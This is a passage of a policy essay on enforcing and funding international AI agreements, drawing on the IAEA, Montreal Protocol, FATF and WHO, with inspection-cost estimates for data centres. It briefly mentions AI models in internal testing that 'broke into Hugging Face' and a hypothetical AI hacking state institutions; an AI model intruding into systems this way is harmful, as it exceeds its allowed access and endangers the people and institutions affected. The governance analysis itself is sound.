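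The disagreement is mainly about what each government thinks would happen if it won. A government that expects a decisive advantage is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one that fears losing control of its own models is in a situation closer to a stag hunt. Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, finds some hope in Beijing's concern for social stability, which an AI system that hacked state institutions would threaten. This gives China a plausible reason to control AI at home, but China might still refuse to let foreigners check the controls.

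A ban on AI trade between the US and China would not be much of a threat. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China has not approved any American models for use at home, and that officials in Washington are moving towards restrictions on Chinese ones. There is still some trade to lose. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. But each restriction the two countries impose now leaves less trade that could be cut off later to enforce a treaty.

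### Tariffs and climate clubs

William Nordhaus, an American economist, proposed a different penalty in 2015. The members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members, including goods unrelated to carbon. In his model of 15 regions, a tariff of a few per cent brought nearly all of them into a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. At $100 a tonne, even a 10% tariff was not enough to keep every region in. As with the ten states, the penalty has to grow with the cost of joining.

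Governments have not built such a club. The G7 founded the Climate Club in 2022, but without the tariff. The European Union acted alone in putting a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods, and Barrett and his co-authors warn that unilateral measures may provoke retaliation. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) had already doubted whether states would see strong trade penalties as credible and legitimate. He recommended separate agreements on individual gases and sectors, so that each could have a suitable penalty.

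A general tariff could hurt even a country that buys and sells little AI abroad. But a state that refused to buy American cars because of how OpenAI tests its models would risk a trade war. Barrett's narrower approach seems better. An agreement on AI and biological weapons, for example, could restrict trade only in AI models and the tools for making DNA to order.

### Referral to the Security Council

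The IAEA cannot impose penalties itself. When a state breaks a safeguards agreement, the agency's board can refer it to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions. This process was slow in the two best-known cases.

In 1993 North Korea refused to let International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors visit two sites where they suspected it was hiding evidence about its plutonium. The IAEA's board referred the case to the UN Security Council that April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After a deal between North Korea and the United States collapsed, the board referred the country to the Council again in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that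 monitored the sanctions.

The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency referred Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December. Iran had a few hundred centrifuges at the time and about 19,000 by 2013. American and European sanctions on its banks and oil sales did most of the economic damage and helped bring about the nuclear deal of 2015, nine years after the first UN sanctions. The deal began to break down when the United States left in 2018. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day.

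Referral to the UN Security Council would be useless against the United States or China because both have vetoes. It might work against a smaller country that let a developer train forbidden models on its territory, if both powers wanted to stop it. Even then, the Council would have to act within weeks, which it has never done in a nuclear case of this kind. A better AI agreement would specify penalties in advance, such as a halt to chip deliveries, that take effect after a finding of cheating unless a vote stops them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a similar clause, which Britain, France and Germany used in 2025 to restore UN sanctions over the objections of Russia and China.

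### When states leave

A state can also escape its obligations by giving notice, and under the Paris Agreement the notice period is one year. The United States left the agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later under a new president, and left again in January 2026. President Trump ordered the country to leave 66 international bodies, including the climate convention and the IPCC.

The WHO constitution has no exit clause. When the United States joined in 1948, Congress reserved the right to leave on a year's notice if the country paid what it owed for the year. The United States left on 22 January 2026 without paying. WHO could object, but it had no means to enforce this condition.

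Trump's list did not include the Montreal Protocol. One explanation is that American companies would eventually lose some of their export markets if the United States left. The protocol's newest trade ban, on HFC refrigerants, starts in 2033. It required at least 70 states to join the amendment, a threshold that was easily met. The trade ban can't be the whole explanation, because American chemical firms also sell the substitutes and lobbied for the amendment. Still, the United States could leave the Paris Agreement, unlike the Montreal Protocol, without losing any trade under it.

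North Korea's exit damaged the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets a state withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It kept the reactor and know-how it had acquired as a member. The other parties have never agreed on whether the exit was legal.

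A three-month notice period for withdrawal would be dangerous for AI if the leading countries were only about six months apart. A longer period would help only if monitoring continued until the last day, so an agreement should keep inspectors' equipment in place until then. The agreement could also release the other parties from their duties as soon as a frontier state gave notice. A departing state's chips would become outdated within a few years, while plutonium remains usable for decades, so the benefit of leaving an AI agreement would shrink with time if suppliers stopped selling chips to that state.

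### Certifying countries instead of inspecting companies

Trager (2026), who co-directs the AI governance initiative at the Oxford Martin School, proposed a body that would avoid much of this machinery in Foreign Affairs on 3 December 2026. The body would write safety standards, certify countries whose laws met them and name those whose laws did not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries. The body would gather data from the firms that supply developers with computing power and from leading developers that agreed to share information, but it would not send inspectors into companies.

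The standards could require states to ban models that pose serious biological risks, make companies accept outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision. Trager thinks governments could found the body within months by a declaration at a summit, without a treaty. In earlier work on the idea, Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) suggested that, to be certified, states might have to restrict both imports from uncertified countries and exports to them.

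His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its members assess one another's laws and regulators, and it publishes a "grey list" of countries with weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst cases. Banks must take extra care with blacklisted countries, and many stop doing business there because a mistake could bring billions in fines and cut off their access to dollars. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

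Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that the penalty of grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Writing in Fortune in 2026, Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, also preferred finance to nuclear arms control as a model for governing AI, on the grounds that private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already global.

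The FATF has changed laws more than results. In 2022 it reported that 76% of the countries it assessed had satisfactory laws and procedures, up from 36% in 2012, but that many performed far worse in practice. Trager says the body he proposes could read American laws to check whether the United States requires incident reports, without sending anyone to California. That would confirm what the law requires, but not whether companies were reporting their incidents. The FATF ran into the same problem. Since 2013 it has graded how well each country's rules work, which its assessors judge by visiting the country and interviewing banks.

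The proposed AI body could probably write standards in 2027, but it might need much longer to get members to penalise anyone. The FATF issued its first recommendations within nine months of its founding, and it adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000, 11 years after it was founded.

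A greater difficulty is that the body may not penalise powerful countries. The FATF's power comes largely from the dollar, and so from the United States. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest possible mark for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF did not put the country on either list. In 2023 it suspended Russia's membership without listing it. Banks can easily stop doing business with a small country that brings them little profit, but few businesses would stop using the best AI models because the country that makes them was on a grey list.

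The United States has no law requiring outside evaluation of frontier models before release, so it would immediately fail the standards that Trager describes. Members would then have to stop buying from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which they almost certainly wouldn't do. Nuclear suppliers have waived a similar rule before. Since 1992 they have generally sold only to countries that accept inspections of all their nuclear material, but in 2008 they exempted India at Washington's request.

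Trager expects Washington and Beijing to join, especially if their trading partners do. His argument resembles Barrett's tipping point, and he names some serious leverage. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines, South Korea memory, and Japan and Taiwan materials. But all four depend on the United States for their defence, and Washington could retaliate by cutting off the American parts used in the Dutch machines. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* notes that the Trump administration's AI diplomacy has concentrated on exporting American technology. Washington therefore has reason to fear closed markets, but also to treat a foreign certificate as a trade barrier.

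China would need a different incentive, because American export controls already deny it the best chips. Certification would be attractive if it restored access to them, but the US government would have to agree. That is possible, since in December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China for a 25% fee. But Amodei and others who want a slower pace also want tighter export controls, and China would gain little from a certificate if it remained cut off whatever it did.

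The proposal looks much stronger for countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and India, which want large data centres and depend on imported chips. Certification could stop developers from moving risky training to whichever of these countries had the weakest rules, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban stopped CFC factories from moving. An informal body could also include Taiwan, which most governments don't recognise as a state. Taiwan already belongs to the FATF's regional partner for Asia and the Pacific as Chinese Taipei.

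### Making customers set the conditions

In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (October 2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr urge countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. The two also propose that these governments share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents, and agree on common red lines before the Geneva summit in June 2027.

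This plan doesn't need US or Chinese consent, because a government can set conditions for what companies sell in its own territory. Companies often find it easier to apply one strict rule everywhere than to run different versions of a product. But they may also stay out of the regulated market. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its new models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

Only 46 countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The producers' trade ban put pressure on buyers. LaForge and Orr instead want buyers to put pressure on AI producers, but each buyer would be tempted to make a separate deal to keep access to the best models. The United States could encourage such deals by threatening tariffs. The Australian Institute of International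 Affairs thinks that middle powers cannot enforce a pause and should instead draft standards that each rival would want to adopt out of self-interest. That may be right about a pause, but testing before release is a much smaller demand, and most leading developers already do some of it.

A rule that covers only products on sale would also miss models still in internal testing, like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. A company should therefore be allowed to sell models in these markets only if it lets evaluators examine all its frontier models, including unreleased ones. Open-weight models would remain a gap, although governments could at least stop banks and hospitals from using untested ones.

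Middle powers could reduce the risk of retaliation by copying the HFC amendment's conditional start date. Each would pass the same market-access law now, but it would take effect only once countries accounting for, say, a third of the world's spending on AI services had passed it. No country would have to face US retaliation alone, and developers would have time to arrange the tests.

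## Paying for the institutions and sharing the benefits

Somebody would have to pay for those tests and for the officials who check them, and poorer countries would expect something in return for taking part. The first cost is that of running an international institution, with its staff, inspectors and laboratories. The second is what states get for joining, such as compensation for the cost of complying or technology they could not otherwise afford. Governments argue about both, but the second is usually far bigger.

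### Fees and gifts

Member states owe the IAEA a yearly fee, called an assessed contribution. The agency bases this fee on the UN's scale, which depends mainly on national income. The United States, the largest payer, has a base rate of 25%, compared with 22% at the UN, according to the IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025). The agency uses a separate formula for the cost of inspections. Most members used to pay less than their normal share of this cost, and a group of mostly rich states made up the difference. The agency began phasing out the discount in 2006, and only one group of countries still gets it, at 12%. An AI inspectorate would probably need a similar discount, because countries without large data centres will object to paying for inspections elsewhere.

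The fees that members pay the IAEA have not kept up with its work. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) set the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. Members had turned down an increase in line with inflation, in effect cutting the budget by 3.8% a year after inflation. Verification gets €171.4 million, or 39% of the operating budget, about four times as much as nuclear safety and security combined. The agency also planned €159.4 million of operational work that it could do only if donors paid for it. Voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of its revenue in 2025, and the Group of 77 (2026), the developing countries' bloc at the UN, warned that relying on them too much could harm the agency's independence.

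WHO relies on gifts much more heavily. In the years before the US departure, fees covered less than a fifth of its spending, and donors earmarked most of the rest for specific projects. An agency funded this way can have plenty of money for polio and too little to investigate a new outbreak. In 2022 the assembly agreed to raise fees in steps, aiming to reach half of the 2022–23 core budget by 2030–31. Members approved 20% increases in 2023 and 2025.

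The United States left WHO partway through this reform. It had given about $1.3 billion in 2022–23, more than any other donor. WHO cut its budget for 2026–27 from a planned $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, halved its senior management team and planned to shrink its staff by more than a fifth by mid-2026. Without the American share, membership fees cover roughly a quarter of the smaller budget, a higher proportion than before, partly because donations fell.

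Higher fees would not have protected WHO from this, because the United States also paid the largest fee. States can also pay late. Members owed the UN $1.586 billion in December 2025, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute, and the UN's 2026 budget abolished 2,900 posts. Fees do, however, prevent donors from choosing which parts of an institution's work get done. An AI institution should therefore use fees to pay for inspections and incident response, and keep a reserve in case a large member leaves. It could safely rely on donations for training courses.

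### What data-centre inspections might cost

The IAEA's spending gives a rough idea of what AI inspections would cost. In 2025 its inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In 2024 their work covered just over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, as the IAEA reported. Dividing the 2026 verification budget by that number gives

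€171.4 million ÷ 1,300 ≈ €132,000 per site per year.

Nobody has a complete list of large AI data centres to multiply this by. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI also has a broader database of more than 500 chip clusters and supercomputers. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counted more than 350 announced campuses that would each need over 100 megawatts, but some are not for AI and developers will not build all of them.

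| Sites inspected | Yearly cost at the nuclear rate | Yearly cost at ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | €11 million | €113 million |
| 350 | €46 million | €461 million |
| 500 | €66 million | €659 million |

The nuclear rate is probably too low for AI. It averages in places with very little nuclear material, whereas the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. It leaves out the agency's management costs, and a proportional share of those would raise it to about €168,000. It also leaves out help from governments. *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), from Australia's Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, reports that the Australian support programme has been supplying expertise for 45 years. Most importantly, nuclear inspectors use mature equipment and visit from time to time, while an AI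 agency would need to monitor chips continuously with instruments that engineers are still developing.

The last column multiplies the rate by ten to allow for all this, but the factor of ten is a guess. Some costs might be lower for AI, because the largest data centres are concentrated in a few countries, while the IAEA has to work in about 190.

Even the highest figure is small compared with the value of the sites inspectors would check. Large AI data centres cost tens of billions of dollars to build, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. At ten times the nuclear rate, inspecting a site worth €10 billion would cost about 0.01% of its price each year, so governments that refuse AI inspections will have reasons other than the expense.

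### Paying the extra cost of complying

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, which began work in 1991, pays developing countries to give up ozone-depleting chemicals. Rich members must cover the "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying compared with carrying on as before.

Suppose a refrigerator factory must spend $1 million on new equipment to stop using CFCs. The substitute costs an extra $300,000 over the period covered by the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, but the new equipment saves $100,000 in electricity, so the incremental cost is $1.2 million. The fund would not pay to expand the factory, and it would pay less if a company from a developed country owned part of it. A committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones approves the grants, so neither side can decide alone which costs are reasonable. For 2024–26, donors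 promised the fund a record $965 million.

The fund paid for larger closures in instalments. In 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to shut down its CFC production over about ten years, subject to yearly independent checks. Scientists later traced illegal CFC-11 production to eastern China, which shows that a country still needs monitoring after the last payment.

States made an expensive mistake when they paid a market price for emission cuts instead of the actual cost. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Michael Wara of Stanford University estimated in 2007 that these credits would be worth about €4.7 billion, although destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories later seemed to produce extra gas to be paid for destroying it.

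Climate donors have mostly promised total amounts of money. In 2009 rich countries set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. According to the OECD, they reached it in 2022, mostly through loans. States had never agreed on what to count, so Oxfam could argue that the real value that year was at most $35 billion. In 2024 states set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, far below the $1.3 trillion developing countries had wanted.

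The Global Fund and Gavi pay for things that are easier to count, such as mosquito nets and vaccine doses. Gavi makes each government pay a growing share of the cost of its vaccines as the country gets richer, until the government pays the full cost. But both organisations have to ask donors for new pledges every few years. In 2025, donors pledged just over $9 billion to Gavi, which had a target of $11.9 billion, and $11.3 billion at the Global Fund's summit, where the target was $18 billion.

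The incremental-cost rule would work well for the practical costs of AI regulation. A fund could pay a government to train evaluators, staff an incident office at night or secure a data centre, because accountants can check each cost. These activities would need money every year, unlike converting a factory, so it would be useful to add Gavi's practice of raising the country's share over time. The rule would not work for compensating a country for holding back its own frontier models. Nobody knows what those models would have been worth, and if the country were the United States or China, nobody else could afford to pay.

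### Technology in exchange for restraint

The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers technology instead of compensation. Its parties promised to allow the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy. The IAEA helps deliver this through its technical cooperation programme, which includes cancer treatment, food safety and water management. It expected to have €129.1 million for the programme in 2026.

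States owe fees for inspections, but the agency's main fund for technical cooperation depends on voluntary payments, with a target of €98 million for 2027. The Group of 77 complained in May 2026 that this money was not "sufficient, assured and predictable". The European Union, in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, stressed the agency's legal obligation to carry out safeguards and thought this work would probably need more funding. Both are right about the commitments they describe, but an AI treaty could avoid the argument by paying for inspections and technical help from the same fees.

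The Pandemic Agreement would set up a more direct exchange of pathogen samples for medical products. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to afford. That dispute led to a 2011 agreement that vaccine makers using WHO's network of flu laboratories would help pay for it and promise WHO some of their products in a pandemic. The Pandemic Agreement would extend this idea to other dangerous pathogens. Countries would share samples and genetic data quickly, and participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made during a pandemic emergency, at least half of that for free.

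The annex has to settle how to enforce this exchange. Once a laboratory has published a virus's genetic sequence, a company can start designing a vaccine without asking for a sample. Many developing countries therefore want users of the data to register and accept binding terms, while richer countries with large drug industries worry that this would slow research. States set a May 2026 deadline for the annex. Even with the annex, the agreement needs 60 ratifications, and it was still not in force in late 2026.

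Model weights create the same difficulty as genetic sequences, because a developer that has published them cannot later demand anything in return. But poorer countries have less to bargain with over AI. Drug companies need their pathogen samples, and most of these countries have nothing comparable to offer AI developers. Some are looking for leverage. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their critical minerals at the UN in September 2026. Minerals are a clumsy form of pressure, since a country cannot withhold them from AI companies without cutting off many other buyers. A promise not to host unregulated training is probably worth more to Washington and Beijing, particularly from countries with cheap electricity and plans for large data centres.

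### Did Atoms for Peace spread the bomb?

Critics of sharing AI often point to Atoms for Peace, a programme President Eisenhower announced in December 1953. The United States declassified nuclear research, trained foreign scientists and exported research reactors, some fuelled with highly enriched uranium. With similar aims, Canada gave India a reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

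Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported in 2014 that IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle was also associated with attempts to get weapons. These correlations may exaggerate the effect, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes attract attention from foreign intelligence agencies and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

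The findings are easier to reconcile if the danger depends on what a country receives. A power reactor that runs on imported fuel provides electricity but leaves its owner dependent on a supplier, while equipment for separating plutonium gives its owner a route to a bomb. Forms of access to AI differ in a similar way. A hospital that uses a model on a company's servers learns little about how to build one, and the company can cut off its access. Anyone who downloads a model's weights has permanent control over that copy and can remove its safeguards. Training methods are the closest equivalent to plutonium separation, because whoever has them can make new models.

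### Where the money for AI could come from

The UN has focused on voluntary funding. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) noted that the secretary-general had sent the General Assembly a report on "innovative voluntary financing" for AI capacity, and they praised the IAEA for combining inspections with technical help. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a global fund of $3 billion, which he observed was less than 1% of a single technology company's yearly revenue. That comparison is a fair measure of how affordable the fund would be, but it is no reason to expect companies to pay. The experience of Gavi and the Global Fund suggests that even popular causes with measurable results fall short of their fundraising targets.

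Governments have so far spent most of their AI testing money on national institutes. Britain started its institute in 2023 with £100 million, Canada promised C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024. Other countries benefit when these institutes publish their methods, but they have no right to ask for a test.

The computing permits that Joel Christoph proposed for the World Economic Forum would also raise money, because developers would buy them at auction. A developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same amount of computing. To use 100 units, a developer with a risk multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 80, while one with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 150. Part of the revenue would pay for auditors and evaluation equipment in countries that lack them. Christoph acknowledges that developers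 might split up training runs to avoid the threshold, and that governments might misuse the monitoring for surveillance.

The proposal rewards safety directly, but auction revenue is an unreliable way to fund an institution. Governments that depend on it have a reason to sell too many permits, and revenue would fall if developers learned to train good models with less computing. The Kyoto Protocol's Adaptation Fund relied on a similarly unreliable source, a 2% share of the credits from most carbon projects in developing countries. It raised about $200 million from selling them, but its income dwindled after the price of credits collapsed in 2012. National treasuries would also probably keep most of the revenue from AI permits, as they do with the revenue from Europe's carbon market.

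A regular fee would be more predictable. American reactor operators pay nearly all of their regulator's budget, and the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, bases its members' fees largely on the size of their merchant fleets. States could likewise pay an AI agency according to the computing power on their territory and recover the money from its owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If inspections cost €461 million a year, those five companies would pay an average of about €65 million each. They would pass some of that on to developers such as Anthropic that rent their chips.

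A small levy on each new chip as it leaves the factory would be better than a fee based on chips in use, which would give owners a reason to hide chips and so undermine the census inspectors need. There are few factories, inspectors would want to count the chips there anyway, and buyers could not reduce their bills by under-reporting later. Because the law would set the levy, companies also could not threaten to take their money to a more lenient inspector.

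### What to share, and who decides

Countries that ask for a share of AI's benefits may want quite different things.

| What they receive | What they can do with it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Access to hosted models | Use AI in schools, clinics and businesses | Misuse, though the supplier can monitor it or cut off access |
| Computing power | Run models of their choice, or train their own | A large enough cluster can train a dangerous model |
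| Evaluation skills | Check models before buying them and investigate incidents | Methods for bringing out dangerous abilities can help attackers |
| Money | Buy any of these | Depends on what they buy |

Evaluation skills are the best place to start because they make countries less dependent on developers' claims, and most of the training involves no dangerous information. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) suggested copying the IAEA's approach to building nuclear safety capacity, which combines training with staff development and networks of experts. Instructors could teach the most sensitive biological and cyber tests only to evaluators with security clearance.

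But skills alone won't satisfy governments that want the technology itself. Bangladesh asked at the UN for technology transfer and affordable access, and India defended each country's right to develop its own models, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Nigeria said it would not surrender its technological future to "paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who got the technology.

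After India's 1974 nuclear test, the main exporters of nuclear technology met privately in London and agreed to restrict sales of enrichment and reprocessing equipment, even to countries that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The restrictions made sense as a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but many developing countries felt that the exporters were taking back part of what the treaty had promised. Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, evaded the restrictions with stolen centrifuge designs and secret purchases.

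An agreement to slow frontier development could meet Dar's objection by also guaranteeing access to existing models. Companies might set aside a fixed share of their computing power for poorer countries, much as vaccine makers would set aside doses. In November 2025 the world had the equivalent of about 15 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, so 1% would have been about 150,000. Renting that many at an assumed price of $2 an hour each would cost about $2.6 billion a year, close to what Guterres wants for his fund.

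150,000 chips in one place might be enough to train a frontier model within months. The reserve should therefore stay in the companies' data centres and run only models that have passed outside tests. The companies could then still switch it off, which is the gatekeeping Dar objected to. A board with equal numbers of supplier and recipient states, like the committee that runs the ozone fund, could decide when a supplier may suspend access. In an emergency, the supplier would need to act immediately, but it could be required to restore access within a few days unless the board agreed that the danger was real.
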